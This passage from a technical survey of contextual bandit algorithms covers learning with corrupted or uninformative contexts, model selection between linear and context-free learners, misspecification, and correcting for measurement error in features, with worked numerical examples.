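| Internet Advertisements | 19.22 ± 0.20 | 21.33 ± 1.38 | 16.21 ± 2.54 | 15.21 ± 1.10 |
| Poker Hand | 62.29 ± 0.21 | 68.57 ± 1.17 | 58.82 ± 3.89 | 57.20 ± 0.91 |

TSCC has the lowest error on all four datasets, but its lead over the contextual sampler is only 1 to 3 percentage points, which is smaller than the contextual sampler's spread in every case. The paper does not explain whether the spread measures variation between runs, between corruption levels or both, so it is hard to judge how reliable the lead is.

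The ranking also changes with the level of corruption, which the averages don't show. On Covertype, the only dataset for which Bouneffouf reports results by level, TSCC did best when 25% or 50% of contexts were false. At 50%, the contextual and context-free samplers had about the same error. At 95%, the context-free sampler did best. TSCC could have matched it by always using its own context-free part, so it probably did worse because it had to learn which part to use. The paper lists corruption levels of 5, 25, 75 and 95%, but discusses results for 25, 50 and 95%.

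Random values are also a fairly easy kind of corruption to handle, because they may look quite unlike real records. A learner that could recognise them would benefit from the good contexts even at 95% corruption. *Corrupted Contextual Bandits* (Bouneffouf, ICASSP 2021) does not compare TSCC with a learner that filters out unusual contexts, or with a linear model that has an explicit intercept. Those comparisons would show whether the third sampler is needed.

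### Using recent rewards when the context fails

A context-free learner uses only each arm's overall average reward, but the recent past is often informative too. Someone who was stressed ten minutes ago is probably still stressed, whatever the sensor reports. In *A New Bandit Setting Balancing Information from State Evolution and Corrupted Context*, Galozy, Nowaczyk and Ohlsson model this with a hidden state that determines both the context and the rewards. The next state depends only on the current one. As in Bouneffouf's model, a useless context sometimes replaces the real one.

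The weighted rule extends to this setting, though the paper does not derive this extension. The average mₐ becomes the arm's expected reward given the history. The

 weight w also depends on the history, because a context that would require an unlikely change of state is more likely to be false.

COMBINE-UCB chooses between a LinUCB model shared by all users and a separate context-free learner for each user. The context-free learner gives more weight to recent rewards and tracks which arms tend to succeed after which others. After a success, it considers only the arms most likely to succeed next, and it adds another candidate after each failure.

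A gradient bandit, called the referee, chooses between the two learners for each user. It keeps a preference score for each learner and picks a learner with probability proportional to e raised to its score. With scores of 1 and −2, it picks the first learner 95.3% of the time. If it picked a learner with probability q, a success raises that learner's score relative to the other's by 2δ(1 − q) and a failure lowers it by δ, where δ is a step size, set to 0.5 in the paper. In the example, a success by the first learner raises its probability of being picked next to 95.5%, while a failure lowers it to 92.4%.

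Because failures count for so much, the referee adapts quickly when a user changes, but it may never settle on the better learner. The paper derives a formula for the long-run probability of choosing the better learner when both have fixed success rates. If the rates are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 61%. With rates of 10% and 5%, which are closer to click rates, it is 53%, barely better than chance. It reaches 100% only if the better learner succeeds in every round. The paper notes that the referee can incur extra regret when the gap between the learners is small, but the problem is more general when success rates are low.

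COMBINE-UCB updates only the learner that the referee chose, because the authors reason that LinUCB would learn nothing useful from a context the referee rejects. When they trained both learners on all the data, regret became more sensitive to the number of arms, particularly for users with useless contexts. But a learner that the referee rarely picks has little chance to improve. In one experiment, the context-free learner kept exploring arms it had hardly tried, which the authors attribute partly to the missing updates. They cite CORRAL, a 2016 algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues, as a better way to balance exploration when choosing among algorithms that are still learning.

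### How well COMBINE-UCB works

The first experiment simulated two groups of users for 2,500 steps. One group had perfect contexts and a rapidly changing state, while the other had useless contexts and a slowly changing state. Later experiments used three real datasets: activities recorded by sensors in a home, body positions during a sequence of movements, and air quality in Beijing. False contexts were added to these datasets, and the results are averages over several levels of corruption. The table shows regret, so lower is better.

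| Learner | Simulation: perfect context, fast change | Simulation: useless context, slow change | Home activities, 15,000 steps | Body positions, 30,000 steps | Air quality, 35,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free, favouring recent rewards | 1,825 | 220 | 4,601 | 21,027 | 25,202 |
| LinUCB | 33 | 1,918 | 4,915 | 13,670 | 19,513 |
| These two combined | 112 | 267 | 4,084 | 10,839 | 19,684 |
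| COMBINE-UCB | 25 | 326 | 4,189 | 12,806 | 19,709 |
| COMBINE-softmax, shared transitions | 25 | 212 | 1,295 | 2,655 | 15,584 |

In the simulation, each single learner fails badly on one group, and every combination does reasonably well on both. But COMBINE-UCB does no better than the plain combination on any of the real datasets. The large improvement comes from COMBINE-softmax, which samples the next arm from learned transition preferences instead of using optimistic estimates.

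Much of that improvement probably comes from how slowly the data change. The home dataset originally had about 320 records for one person and 500 for the other. Resampling it every minute and filling the gaps with the last value produced 19,517 and 30,208 records. The same activity therefore continues for about an hour on average, and a learner can do well by repeating whatever last worked. Smoothing the air-quality data reduced the regret of COMBINE-softmax from 15,584 to 3,568, but LinUCB's fell only to 17,013. The experiments are good evidence that history can replace a bad context when the state changes slowly. They reveal less about how to separate good contexts from bad ones, because the referee learns how reliable each user's contexts are overall, not which individual contexts are good.

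In some reported cases, combining learners does worse than using one alone. With perfect contexts, linear Thompson sampling alone had a regret of 15, against 25 for COMBINE-UCB. When the context is mostly useless and the state also changes quickly, neither learner does well for long, and switching between them can lead to more regret than using LinUCB alone.

### Finding the hidden state

A learner can also choose arms partly to find out what the hidden state is. *Information-Gathering in Latent Bandits* (Galozy, 2022) studies a learner that already knows how rewards depend on the state and how the state changes. Its method may play an arm with a lower expected reward if the reward helps identify the state, whereas earlier methods always played the arm with the highest expected reward under the learner's current beliefs. The method reduced regret on simulated and real data. Playing such an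 arm is especially useful when the context is uninformative, because rewards are then the only evidence about the state.

Rewards can be weak evidence, however. *Beyond Random Noise* (Galozy, Alawadi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the best arm in each state has an average reward of 2 and every other arm has 1.05, with a standard deviation of 2. When the state changes, the learner cannot identify the new state from a few low rewards, so it depends heavily on knowing how states tend to follow one another. In the paper's system, users share this knowledge in anonymised form. For a given level of privacy, adding random noise to each user's record led to the highest regret. Averaging over groups of similar users, sometimes with noise added, worked better. This noise affects the shared transition probabilities and not the context, but it weakens the information a learner would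 rely on when the context fails.

More recent papers try to track the hidden state with fewer assumptions. *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (2026) uses the history of arms and rewards as a substitute for context and adds regular probing, in which the learner tries different arms in a coordinated pattern to compare their rewards. With several users, it can try different arms at the same time, and with a single user it tries them one after another. In *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (ICML 2026), Li and Stoltz study a problem closer to that of COMBINE-UCB. In their setting, the hidden state may affect both the contexts and the rewards and may change often. They ask whether a learner that never observes this state can still achieve sublinear regret.

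## How can a learner tell whether the features help at all?

If the observed context is uninformative in every round, the learner should ignore the features, but it rarely knows this in advance. Using features that don't matter slows learning down. A context-free bandit with K arms has worst-case regret of order √(KT). Suppose instead that there are S equally common contexts and the learner runs a separate bandit for each, although the same arm is best in all of them. Each bandit gets T/S rounds and has regret of order √(KT/S), so the total is of order

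S × √(KT/S) = √(SKT)

With 5 arms, 100,000 rounds and 100 contexts, this is about 7,071, against 707 for the context-free bandit, ignoring constants.

A linear model reduces the regret from using features because it applies what it learns in one context to others. When there are only a few arms, the best linear algorithms have regret of order (√d + √K)√T, compared with d√T when the number of arms is unlimited. With 50 features, the few-arm rate gives a regret of about 2,900 in the same example, still four times that of the context-free bandit.

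Ignoring useful features is a worse mistake in the long run, because the loss grows every round. With the reading whose sign is wrong 40% of the time, any fixed arm earns 0.04 less per round than the best policy that uses the reading, or 4,000 less over 100,000 rounds. A learner that ran a separate bandit for each of the two possible readings would have regret of about 630 against that policy over the same number of rounds.

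The right choice therefore depends on how long the learner will run. *Osom* (Chatterji, Muthukumar and Bartlett, 2020) cites the Yahoo news experiments, in which the more complex models outperformed the simpler ones when the algorithm ran for a whole day rather than half a day. The paper proposes an algorithm that makes the choice itself.

### OSOM: ignore the features until that costs too much

OSOM, first published in 2019, assumes that

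reward of arm a = μₐ + θᵀxₐ + noise

where μₐ is the arm's average reward and the features xₐ average zero. If θ is zero, the features are useless and the problem is an ordinary context-free bandit.

The algorithm plays each arm once and then computes two choices in every round. The context-free choice is the arm with the highest optimistic average reward. The linear choice is the arm with the highest optimistic estimate given the features, much as in LinUCB. OSOM plays the context-free choice, but it also keeps a running total of what the linear model predicted for its own choices. It carries on in this way as long as

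Σ (optimistic prediction for the linear choice − reward received) ≤ W(t)

The threshold W(t) grows like (√d + √K)√t, which is roughly the regret a linear algorithm would have had by round t anyway. If the sum exceeds the threshold, OSOM plays the linear choice in all remaining rounds.

If the features are useless, the linear model's predictions can exceed the rewards only through estimation error, which W(t) is large enough to cover. With high probability, OSOM then never switches, and its regret is that of the context-free algorithm, which grows like log T divided by the gap between the arms. If the features matter, the rewards received before any switch are within W(t) of an optimistic estimate of what the best linear policy would have earned, so regret up to that point is at most about 2W(t). After a switch, the linear algorithm adds at most another 2W(T). The total is of order (√d + √K)√T,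 as if the learner had used the features from the start.

The test checks whether ignoring the features has lost more reward than learning to use them would have, not whether θ is exactly zero. With 50 features and 5 arms, W(t) is about 9.3√t, ignoring constants and logarithms. If using the features would add 0.4 to the reward per round, the shortfall passes the threshold after about 540 rounds, when the learner has lost about 220. If they would add 0.04, this takes about 54,000 rounds and the loss is about 2,200. If they would add only 0.01, OSOM does not switch within 100,000 rounds and loses 1,000, which is less than the 2,900 in the linear algorithm's guarantee. The threshold in the proof has much larger constants, so a learner that used it as written would switch later.

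Chatterji and colleagues ran a small simulation with 5 arms, 50 features and 300 rounds. When the features were useless, OSOM had much lower regret than the linear algorithm. When they were useful, OSOM and the linear algorithm performed almost identically, while the context-free algorithm's regret grew linearly.

These guarantees require a strong condition. In every round, each arm's features must be random, independent of the past and of the other arms' features, and must vary by some minimum amount in every direction. OSOM needs this condition because it never explores to learn θ. While it plays the arm with the best average, its only evidence about θ comes from that arm's features, so those features must vary enough to reveal every weight.

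The condition rules out a very common setting. Suppose a health app receives one stress score and has separate weights for sending a prompt and for staying silent. In the single-θ form of the model, each arm's feature vector is zero in the other arm's block. Neither arm's features then vary in every direction, so records of one arm can't be used to learn the other arm's weights.

### Detecting useful features without learning their weights

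Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2019), in *Model selection for contextual bandits*, weaken this condition by paying for some random exploration. They use the random plays to estimate a single number, the square loss gap, which is the average squared difference between the best linear predictions with and without the extra features. When the alternative is to use only each arm's average reward, it equals

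E = θᵀΣθ

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over contexts and arms. E is the part of the variance in rewards that the features explain. It is zero if the features are useless, and ignoring them costs at most √(4KE) per round.

If the learner estimates E by fitting the weights with regression and inserting them into the formula, the errors in the weights are squared and cannot cancel out. With n random plays and a noise variance of 1, the squared errors add about d/n to the estimate, even when the true value is zero. Keeping this bias small takes many more plays than there are features, and by then the learner could have learned the weights.

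The estimator that Foster and colleagues use never multiplies a reward by itself. For each pair of different exploration rounds s and t it computes

(xₛrₛ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xₜrₜ)

and then averages over all pairs. Here r is the reward minus the average reward of the arm. The average of xr is Σθ, so the average of the product is θᵀΣ Σ⁻¹ Σθ, which is E. The noise in two different rounds is independent, so it raises the product as often as it lowers it. About n²/2 pairs share in the averaging, and for useless features the remaining error is about √(2d)/n.

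With 10,000 features and 1,000 random plays, the learner has too few rewards to fit the weights, but its estimate of E has a typical error of only about 0.14, so it would notice features that explain a variance of 0.5. The formula requires Σ, which the learner can estimate from far more data than it has rewards, because it sees the features of every arm in every round. This method doesn't work for every kind of model. Foster and colleagues note that earlier work had ruled out estimating the loss from so few observations for sparse linear models, in which only a few unknown features matter.

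The ModCB algorithm takes a series of feature sets, each containing the one before, and starts with the smallest. In round t it plays a random arm with probability of about t^(−1/3), and otherwise follows a bandit algorithm restricted to the current set. ModCB uses a bandit algorithm that doesn't assume a correct reward model, because LinUCB's confidence widths fail when the current set omits features that matter. Whenever the estimated gap between the current set and a larger one is clearly above zero, ModCB moves to the larger set.

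If d is the size of the smallest set that contains all the relevant features, ModCB has regret of order

T^(2/3) d^(1/3)

The first factor comes from exploration. Playing a random arm with probability t^(−1/3) gives about T^(2/3) random plays, which can leave a gap of up to √d/T^(2/3) undetected. The resulting loss is at most about T times the square root of that gap, or T^(2/3) d^(1/4). With the ordinary regression estimate, the loss would be T^(2/3) √d, which exceeds T once d is larger than T^(2/3) and so guarantees nothing. ModCB's rate is sublinear whenever d grows more slowly than T. A different exploration rate gives T^(3/4) + √(Td), which matches the best possible rate if d is at least √T. Foster and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could achieve √(Td) for every d.

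ModCB still needs the features to vary in every direction, but only on average over the arms. The health app can satisfy this condition because random plays produce records for both arms. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the variation shrinks. If the smallest variance in any direction falls to a quarter of its original value, the first bound grows eightfold.

In a simulation with 1,000 features, of which the first 10 were enough, ModCB had lower regret than LinUCB using all 1,000 features. On average, it also had lower regret than an algorithm set to use only the first 10, because ModCB sometimes stopped at a smaller set and learned a nearly optimal policy sooner.

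### Dropping the diversity condition

When some features hardly vary or duplicate one another, Σ⁻¹ is huge or does not exist, and the estimator fails. The eigenvalues of Σ measure how much the features vary in each direction. *Universal and data-adaptive algorithms for model selection in linear contextual bandits* (Muthukumar and Krishnamurthy, 2021) solves the problem by replacing every eigenvalue of the estimated Σ that is below a cutoff γ with γ. Since the weights have bounded length, a direction in which the features barely vary can barely affect the reward, so little is lost by discounting it.

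With γ = (d/T)^(1/3), the resulting algorithm, ModCB.U, has regret of order T^(5/6) when the features are useless and d^(1/6) T^(5/6) when they help. The cutoff can leave a square loss gap of order γ undetected, which can add regret of order T√γ = d^(1/6) T^(5/6). The contexts must still be independent draws from a fixed distribution, but they no longer need to satisfy a diversity condition.

The table compares the guarantees for choosing between a context-free bandit and a linear one. The numbers are for 100,000 rounds and 50 features, ignoring the number of arms, constants and logarithms.

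| Algorithm | Condition on the features | Regret if they are useless | Regret if they help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free bandit | none | √T (320) | linear |
| LinUCB | none | √(dT) (2,200) | √(dT) (2,200) |
| OSOM | random, varied for every arm | log T / gap | √(dT) (2,200) |
| ModCB | random, varied on average over arms | T^(2/3) (2,200) | d^(1/3) T^(2/3) (7,900) |
| ModCB.U | random | T^(5/6) (14,700) | d^(1/6) T^(5/6) (28,200) |

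Judged by these guarantees, testing whether the features help is often not worthwhile. LinUCB's regret with useless features is √(dT), so ModCB's guarantee of T^(2/3) is better only if d exceeds T^(1/3), which is about 46 for 100,000 rounds. For ModCB.U, d must exceed T^(2/3), or about 2,150. With that many features, ModCB.U's regret guarantee when the features help is about 53,000, or more than 0.5 per round. These are upper bounds, and the algorithms may do much better in practice, as ModCB did in its simulation. But someone with 20 features and 100,000 rounds has little reason to test them unless OSOM's condition holds.

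A second algorithm from Muthukumar and Krishnamurthy, ModCB.A, avoids some of the unnecessary exploration. Before each round, it checks whether the features of its preferred arm would keep its data varied enough. If so, it plays that arm. Otherwise, it considers a random one. ModCB.A matches OSOM's rates when every arm's features are diverse, and ModCB's rates when they are diverse only on average.

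All these results are for linear models. Muthukumar and Krishnamurthy also cite a construction of nonlinear models for which no algorithm can adapt in this way, even when the contexts are random.

### Features that help on average can be false today

OSOM and ModCB test over many rounds whether the features help. Even a correct result may not show whether the context in the current round is genuine.

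Suppose a fraction p of contexts are replaced with random draws from the same distribution. As in the weighted rule for Bouneffouf's problem, the expected reward is still linear in the observed context, but with weights (1 − p)θ. The square loss gap shrinks to (1 − p)²E, so the number of random plays needed to detect it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p)². At p = 0.5 the learner needs 4 times as many plays, and at p = 0.95 it needs 400 times as many. In both cases, a learner that runs long enough will correctly conclude that the features help. This conclusion is the same for every context, whereas in the blood test with the faulty machine, the learner needed to trust ordinary values and discount extreme ones.

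The switch is also permanent. If a sensor works for the first half of a run and then fails, OSOM will probably have switched to the linear model before the failure and will keep using it afterwards. The proofs exclude this case by assuming that contexts come from the same process throughout.

### Testing whether the reward is linear

Features make the learning problem larger when there are few arms, but they can make it smaller when there are thousands, because a linear model predicts the rewards of arms that the learner has never tried. A context-free bandit then learns more slowly, but using the features risks misspecification, since the true mean rewards may not be a linear function of them.

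*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) studies N arms with fixed features, so the context does not change from round to round. Corrupted features are one source of misspecification, because rewards that are linear in the true features are generally not linear in the corrupted ones.

Any algorithm with the optimal d√T regret on all linear problems provably has linear regret on some problem in which a single arm breaks the linear pattern. Suppose there are a million rounds, 5 features and 1,000 inferior arms, each with an average reward about 1 below the best arm's. Regret of order d√T allows about 5,000 plays of inferior arms, or five per arm on average, so at least one arm gets no more than five. Now change the problem so that this arm is the best, although its features still predict a low reward. Five plays may well fail to reveal the change, so with a probability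 that does not shrink as T grows, the algorithm carries on as before and loses a constant amount per round. A context-free algorithm would try every arm often enough to detect the change, with regret of order √(NT), or about 32,000 in this example.

The same paper proposes a test for cases in which many arms deviate from the linear model. The learner plays d arms k times each, fits the weights and uses them to predict the reward of one more arm, with a confidence interval. It then plays that arm k times and computes a second interval from those rewards alone. If the two intervals overlap, it commits to OFUL, a version of LinUCB, for the rest of the run. Otherwise it commits to UCB, the standard optimistic context-free algorithm. For example, suppose there is a single feature, and an arm with feature value 1 has an average reward of 0.3. The linear model then predicts a reward of 0.6 for an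 arm with feature value 2. If that arm averages 0.4 over enough plays, the learner rejects the linear model.

This test uses only d + 1 arms. With 1,000 arms and 20 features, it has a 2.1% chance of including a single deviant arm chosen at random, so it nearly always misses the case in the impossibility proof. Even when deviations are common, the bound on expected regret contains the term (δ + β)T, up to a constant. The probability that noise hides a deviation, δ, falls quickly as k grows. The share of groups of d + 1 arms that happen to look nearly linear, β, is a property of the problem, so more plays don't reduce it. Unless β is zero or shrinks as T grows, the bound is linear in T.

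The choice of k also matters in practice. Ghosh and colleagues grouped Yahoo search data into 500 arms with 50 features. A linear fit to the mean ratings was off by 0.15 on average and by up to 0.67. With k = 70, the test correctly chose UCB, but only after 3,570 rounds of sampling. With k = 10, it wrongly chose OFUL, and regret was high from then on. The right k depends on the size of the deviations, which the learner doesn't know beforehand.

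### When a wrong model does no harm

A linear model can predict rewards badly and still pick the right arm. The usual theory doesn't reflect this, because it measures misspecification by the largest error ε over all arms. Algorithms then have regret of order d√T + ε√d T, and a term of order εT is unavoidable in the worst case.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, let the permitted error depend on the arm. Their condition is

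error at an arm ≤ ρ × (best reward − reward of that arm), for some ρ < 1

The linear model must be exact for the best arm but can be far off for bad ones. An arm that is worse than the best by g still looks worse by at least (1 − ρ)g, so the best arm still ranks first. Errors in the model also matter less as the learner improves, because the model can be only slightly wrong about an arm with little regret. Liu and colleagues use this to show that misspecification causes at most a fraction of the total regret. They show that LinUCB keeps its √T rate if ρ is at most of order 1/(d√log T), which is about 0.03 with ten features and 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants. A different algorithm, which eliminates arms in batches, allows ρ of order 1/√d, or about 0.3.

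The error can be even larger than the gap between the arms. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with two arms and one feature. Arm 1 has feature value 3 and an average reward of 20, while arm 2 has feature value 1 and an average reward of 18. Every linear model misses at least one of these rewards by 8.5 or more, although they differ by only 2. Without noise, fitting arm 1 alone gives a weight of about 6.7, and fitting arm 2 alone gives 18. Least squares returns a value between these two, however often the learner has played each arm. Any positive weight correctly ranks arm 1 higher, so the learner always chooses the better arm.

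If the rewards were 18 and 20 instead, the weight would still be positive and the learner would still choose arm 1, losing 2 per round forever. The best linear fit would be off by 10.5 instead of 8.5, but rewards of 30 and 28 would give an even larger error, 13.5, and do no harm. The harm depends on whether every possible fit, from every possible mix of plays, ranks the best arm first. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that whenever this holds, unmodified LinUCB has regret of order √T, as does a simple algorithm that plays the arm with the highest estimated reward and explores at random with probability 1/√t. They extend the result to contextual bandits. A linearity test would reject the model in the harmless case as well as the harmful one, and with many arms the learner would then incur extra regret from a context-free search it did not need.

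### Running several learners under a master

The learner can run several algorithms side by side instead of testing a particular model, and let a master algorithm choose which one to follow in each round. The master treats the algorithms as arms, as the third sampler in Bouneffouf's TSCC does. As with the referee in COMBINE-UCB, an algorithm that the master rarely chooses has little chance to improve. For example, LinUCB may do worse than a context-free algorithm for the first thousand rounds and better after that, but a master that soon stops choosing it won't detect the later improvement.

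CORRAL deals with this by increasing the learning rate for an algorithm whose probability of being chosen has become very low, so that the algorithm can recover quickly. The original version required changes to each algorithm. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) replaces these changes with a wrapper that fits almost any algorithm. Each time the master selects an algorithm, the algorithm acts as usual and then repeats a policy picked at random from its own past. The master receives only the reward from the second step. The expected loss in that step is the algorithm's average regret so far, which falls more smoothly than its regret in individual rounds.

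This approach needs no diversity condition, but its regret guarantee can be worse than the best algorithm's. If the best algorithm has regret c√T and c is known, CORRAL achieves the same rate. If c is unknown, the guarantee becomes c²√T. For a linear algorithm, c is about √d, so the rate rises from √(dT) to d√T, or from about 2,200 to 15,800 with 50 features and 100,000 rounds. EXP3.P, a simpler master that picks every algorithm with at least a fixed probability, has a guarantee of cT^(2/3), which is about 15,200 in this case.

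Cutkosky, Das and Purohit (2020), in *Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits*, use an optimistic master. Each algorithm comes with a claimed regret bound, and the master follows the one with the highest optimistic average reward. It permanently drops any algorithm whose rewards fall too far below its own earlier averages to be consistent with its claim. If algorithm j has regret Cⱼ√T, the combined regret is of order

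Cⱼ²Tηⱼ + Tηⱼ + Σ 1/ηᵢ

where the sum runs over the other algorithms. The user chooses the numbers η, which determine how the overhead is divided among the algorithms.

Suppose the candidates are UCB and LinUCB, with 5 arms, 50 features, 100,000 rounds and both values of η set to 1/√(KT). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives a regret bound of about 1,600 if the features are useless and 13,100 if they help. The bound for LinUCB alone is about 2,900 either way. Using the master would therefore reduce regret by at most about 1,300 if the features are useless, and could increase it by about 10,000 if they help. The master is easier to justify when the candidates differ more, or when one of them might have linear regret.

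Part of this overhead is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues construct two algorithms, one with no regret, such that any master choosing between them has regret of order at least √T/log T. The other algorithm improves just fast enough that the master can never reliably identify the better one. OSOM can still achieve logarithmic regret because it chooses between related models rather than arbitrary algorithms. Its linear model includes the context-free one as a special case, and diverse features let it gather evidence about the linear model without ever following it.

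Another lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without a master. For any algorithm, given k arms and T rounds, there is a linear problem with one feature and an unstructured problem on which its two regrets multiply to at least T(k − 1)/e². With 50 arms and 100,000 rounds, the product is at least about 663,000, so if the algorithm's regret is at most 100 on the linear problem, it is at least about 6,600 on the unstructured one.

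## Why does random noise in the features mislead standard algorithms, and can it be corrected?

Noise in a feature can mislead LinUCB and Thompson sampling because both rely on least squares, which gives a noisy feature a smaller weight than it has in the true reward model. Statisticians call this effect attenuation and have a standard correction for it. In a bandit, the correction fails unless the learner also accounts for how it chose its arms, and in some problems the learner does better without any correction.

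### How noise shrinks the weights

Take a single arm with a single feature x, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and let the reward be θx plus noise. The learner sees x̃ = x + ε, where the error ε also has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. With many records, the least-squares slope approaches

(average of x̃r) / (average of x̃²) = θ / (1 + 1) = θ/2

The error is unrelated to the reward, so on average it adds nothing to the numerator of the slope estimate. But it adds its variance to the denominator, which halves the estimate.

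In general, the slope shrinks by the factor

variance of x / (variance of x + variance of ε)

which statisticians call the reliability of the reading. In a simulation in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, a reliability of 0.2 reduced the estimated effect by 80%, as the formula predicts.

More data won't recover the true weight. If θ is 1 and the learner has 10,000 records, LinUCB's confidence width would need a multiplier β of about 71 to cover the true weight. The usual formula gives a β of about 5 when the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1.

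With several features, the estimate approaches

(Σₓ + Σₑ)⁻¹ Σₓ θ

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the true features and Σₑ is that of the errors. If the features are correlated, part of the weight moves from one to another. Suppose two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and only the first affects the reward, with a weight of 1. If the first reading has an error variance of 1 and the second is exact, least squares gives them weights of about 0.26 and 0.59. The irrelevant feature gets the larger weight because it helps to predict the relevant one.

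A feature's overall reliability can therefore be a poor guide to how much measurement error biases its estimated effect. The same simulation study used blood pressure, measured with error, to predict creatinine in people of a given age. Making blood pressure depend on age raised its reliability to as much as 0.98, but the estimated effect was still 62.5% too small. The bias depends on how much blood pressure varies among people of the same age, compared with the measurement error.

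### When shrinkage changes the choice

If noise shrinks every estimated weight by the same factor, the ranking of the arms doesn't change. Suppose arm A's expected reward is x₁ and arm B's is 0.7x₂, where the two features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If both readings are 1, A scores 1 and B scores 0.7 under the true weights. An error variance of 1 in both features halves both weights, giving estimated scores of 0.5 and 0.35, so A still ranks first. But if only the first feature is noisy, the estimated scores are 0.5 and 0.7, and the learner picks B.

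A constant term works like an exact feature. If arm B instead always gives a reward of 0.4, a learner with the true weights chooses A whenever the reading of x₁ is above 0.4. With the shrunken weight, it chooses A only when the reading is above 0.8.

This kind of distortion caused LinUCB and Thompson sampling to have linear regret in the simulation by Guo and colleagues where the errors never changed the best arm. Arm 1 gives a reward of x₁, the first feature, and arm 0 gives −x₁. The second feature does not affect the reward. The true context is (1, 3), (−3, 1), (−1, −3) or (3, −1), with equal probability. Each round adds the same error, either 0.9x₁ or −0.9x₁, to both features. This error never changes the sign of the first feature, so a learner that followed that sign would always choose the best arm.

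However, least squares fitted to records from randomly chosen arms gives arm 1 weights of about 0.69 and −0.31. When the true context is (1, 3) and the error is −0.9, the readings are 0.1 and 2.1. Arm 1's estimated reward is then 0.69 × 0.1 − 0.31 × 2.1 = −0.58, so the learner picks arm 0 and loses 2. With these weights, the learner makes this kind of mistake in a quarter of all rounds.

### Subtracting the noise

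The textbook correction removes the extra variance from the denominator:

θ̂ = (average of x̃x̃ᵀ − Σₑ)⁻¹ (average of x̃r)

With one feature and a variance of 1 for both signal and error, this gives θ/(2 − 1) = θ. The method requires the error covariance Σₑ but no other details of the error distribution.

*Challenges for Predictive Modeling With Neural Network Techniques* notes that such corrections often rely on replicate measurements. If someone measures the same quantity twice with independent errors, half the average squared difference between the readings estimates the error variance. Running a stress-detection program twice on the same heart recording wouldn't meet this requirement, because it would give the same score, and the same error, both times. For health apps, Guo and colleagues suggest estimating the variance from earlier studies.

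If the learner subtracts the wrong error variance, it estimates the weight θ incorrectly. When the true error variance is 1, subtracting 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.83θ, and subtracting 1.5 gives 2θ. Subtracting 2 makes the denominator zero. Overestimating the noise therefore distorts the estimate more than underestimating it by the same amount.

### Why the correction fails in a bandit

The correction assumes that the errors average zero in the data used for the estimate. But a bandit learner estimates each arm's weights from the rounds in which it played that arm, and it chose the arm in those rounds using the noisy features.

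Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem using a single feature whose true value is always 1. Each reading of the feature has an error drawn uniformly from between −2 and 2, with variance 1.33. Arm 0 has a weight of −1, and a fixed policy plays it with probability 1/3 when the reading is above a cut-off and 2/3 otherwise.

With a cut-off of 0, low readings are overrepresented among the records for arm 0. These readings average 0.7 instead of 1, an average error of −0.3. Their mean square is 1.93, and subtracting 1.33 leaves 0.6, although the square of the true feature is 1. The average of x̃r is −0.7, so the corrected estimate is −0.7/0.6, or about −1.17. The estimate is −1.53 with a cut-off of 0.5, and −1 with a cut-off of −0.5, where the distortions happen to cancel. The estimate therefore depends on the policy, even though this policy never learns.

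To fix this, Guo and colleagues weight each record by how unlikely the choice was. Let π(a | x̃) be the probability with which the learner chose arm a after seeing the reading, and let p(a) be a probability set in advance without reference to the readings, such as 1/2. A round in which the learner played arm a gets the weight

w = p(a) / π(a | x̃)

and all other rounds get a weight of 0. If the error covariance is constant, the estimate for arm a is

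θ̂ₐ = (average of w x̃x̃ᵀ − p(a)Σₑ)⁻¹ (average of w x̃r)

where the averages run over all rounds. In the example with a cut-off of 0, records of arm 0 with readings above 0 get a weight of 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5, and those with lower readings get 0.75. High and low readings then count as much as they would if the learner had chosen by flipping a coin, and the estimate approaches −1.

The weights require every arm to have a positive probability of being played in every round. Standard LinUCB doesn't meet this requirement, because it always plays the arm with the highest score. The estimate also becomes less precise as the probabilities fall. If q is the smallest probability of any arm so far, the error after t rounds is of order d/√(qt).

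### MEB

Guo and colleagues use this estimate in Measurement Error Bandit (MEB), which they first published in 2023. With two arms, MEB starts with a warm-up period in which it can choose an arm by coin flip. In each later round, it computes the weighted and corrected estimates, applies them to the noisy reading and finds the arm with the higher score. It plays that arm with probability 1 − p and the other with probability p, and records the probability for later estimates. A version for more than two arms works the same way.

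More random exploration improves the estimates but adds regret directly, and the choice p = t^(−1/3) balances the two effects. Exploration then adds regret of order T^(2/3) in total. The estimation error in round t is of order d/√(t^(2/3)) = d t^(−1/3), which sums to order dT^(2/3). MEB therefore has regret of order dT^(2/3) against the true-context benchmark, provided the errors never change which arm looks better under the true weights. Guo and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can improve on this rate.

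If p stays constant, the estimation error falls like 1/√t and regret is of order d√T against a benchmark that must also play the inferior arm with probability p. This benchmark is sensible for a clinical trial that must keep exploring so that researchers can analyse the data afterwards. Constant exploration has linear regret against a benchmark that always plays the best arm.

These guarantees apply mainly to long runs. The proof of the T^(2/3) rate uses a warm-up of 2dT^(2/3) rounds. With ten features, the warm-up would take 9,283 rounds out of 10,000, or 200,000 out of a million.

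MEB can also use an estimated error covariance. This adds regret of at most order d times the sum, over all rounds, of the error in the averaged covariance estimate. If more auxiliary data come in and this error shrinks like 1/√t, the bound on the added regret grows like √T. If the error never shrinks, the bound is linear in T.

### The assumption that errors leave the best arm unchanged

The weighted estimate approaches the true weights even if the errors change the apparent ranking of the arms. Guo and colleagues need the assumption about the ranking because MEB, even after learning the true weights, applies them to noisy readings. If the errors shift the gap between the arms by at most a fraction ρ, the regret is at most 1/(1 − ρ) times what it would be with exact readings, or ten times at ρ = 0.9.

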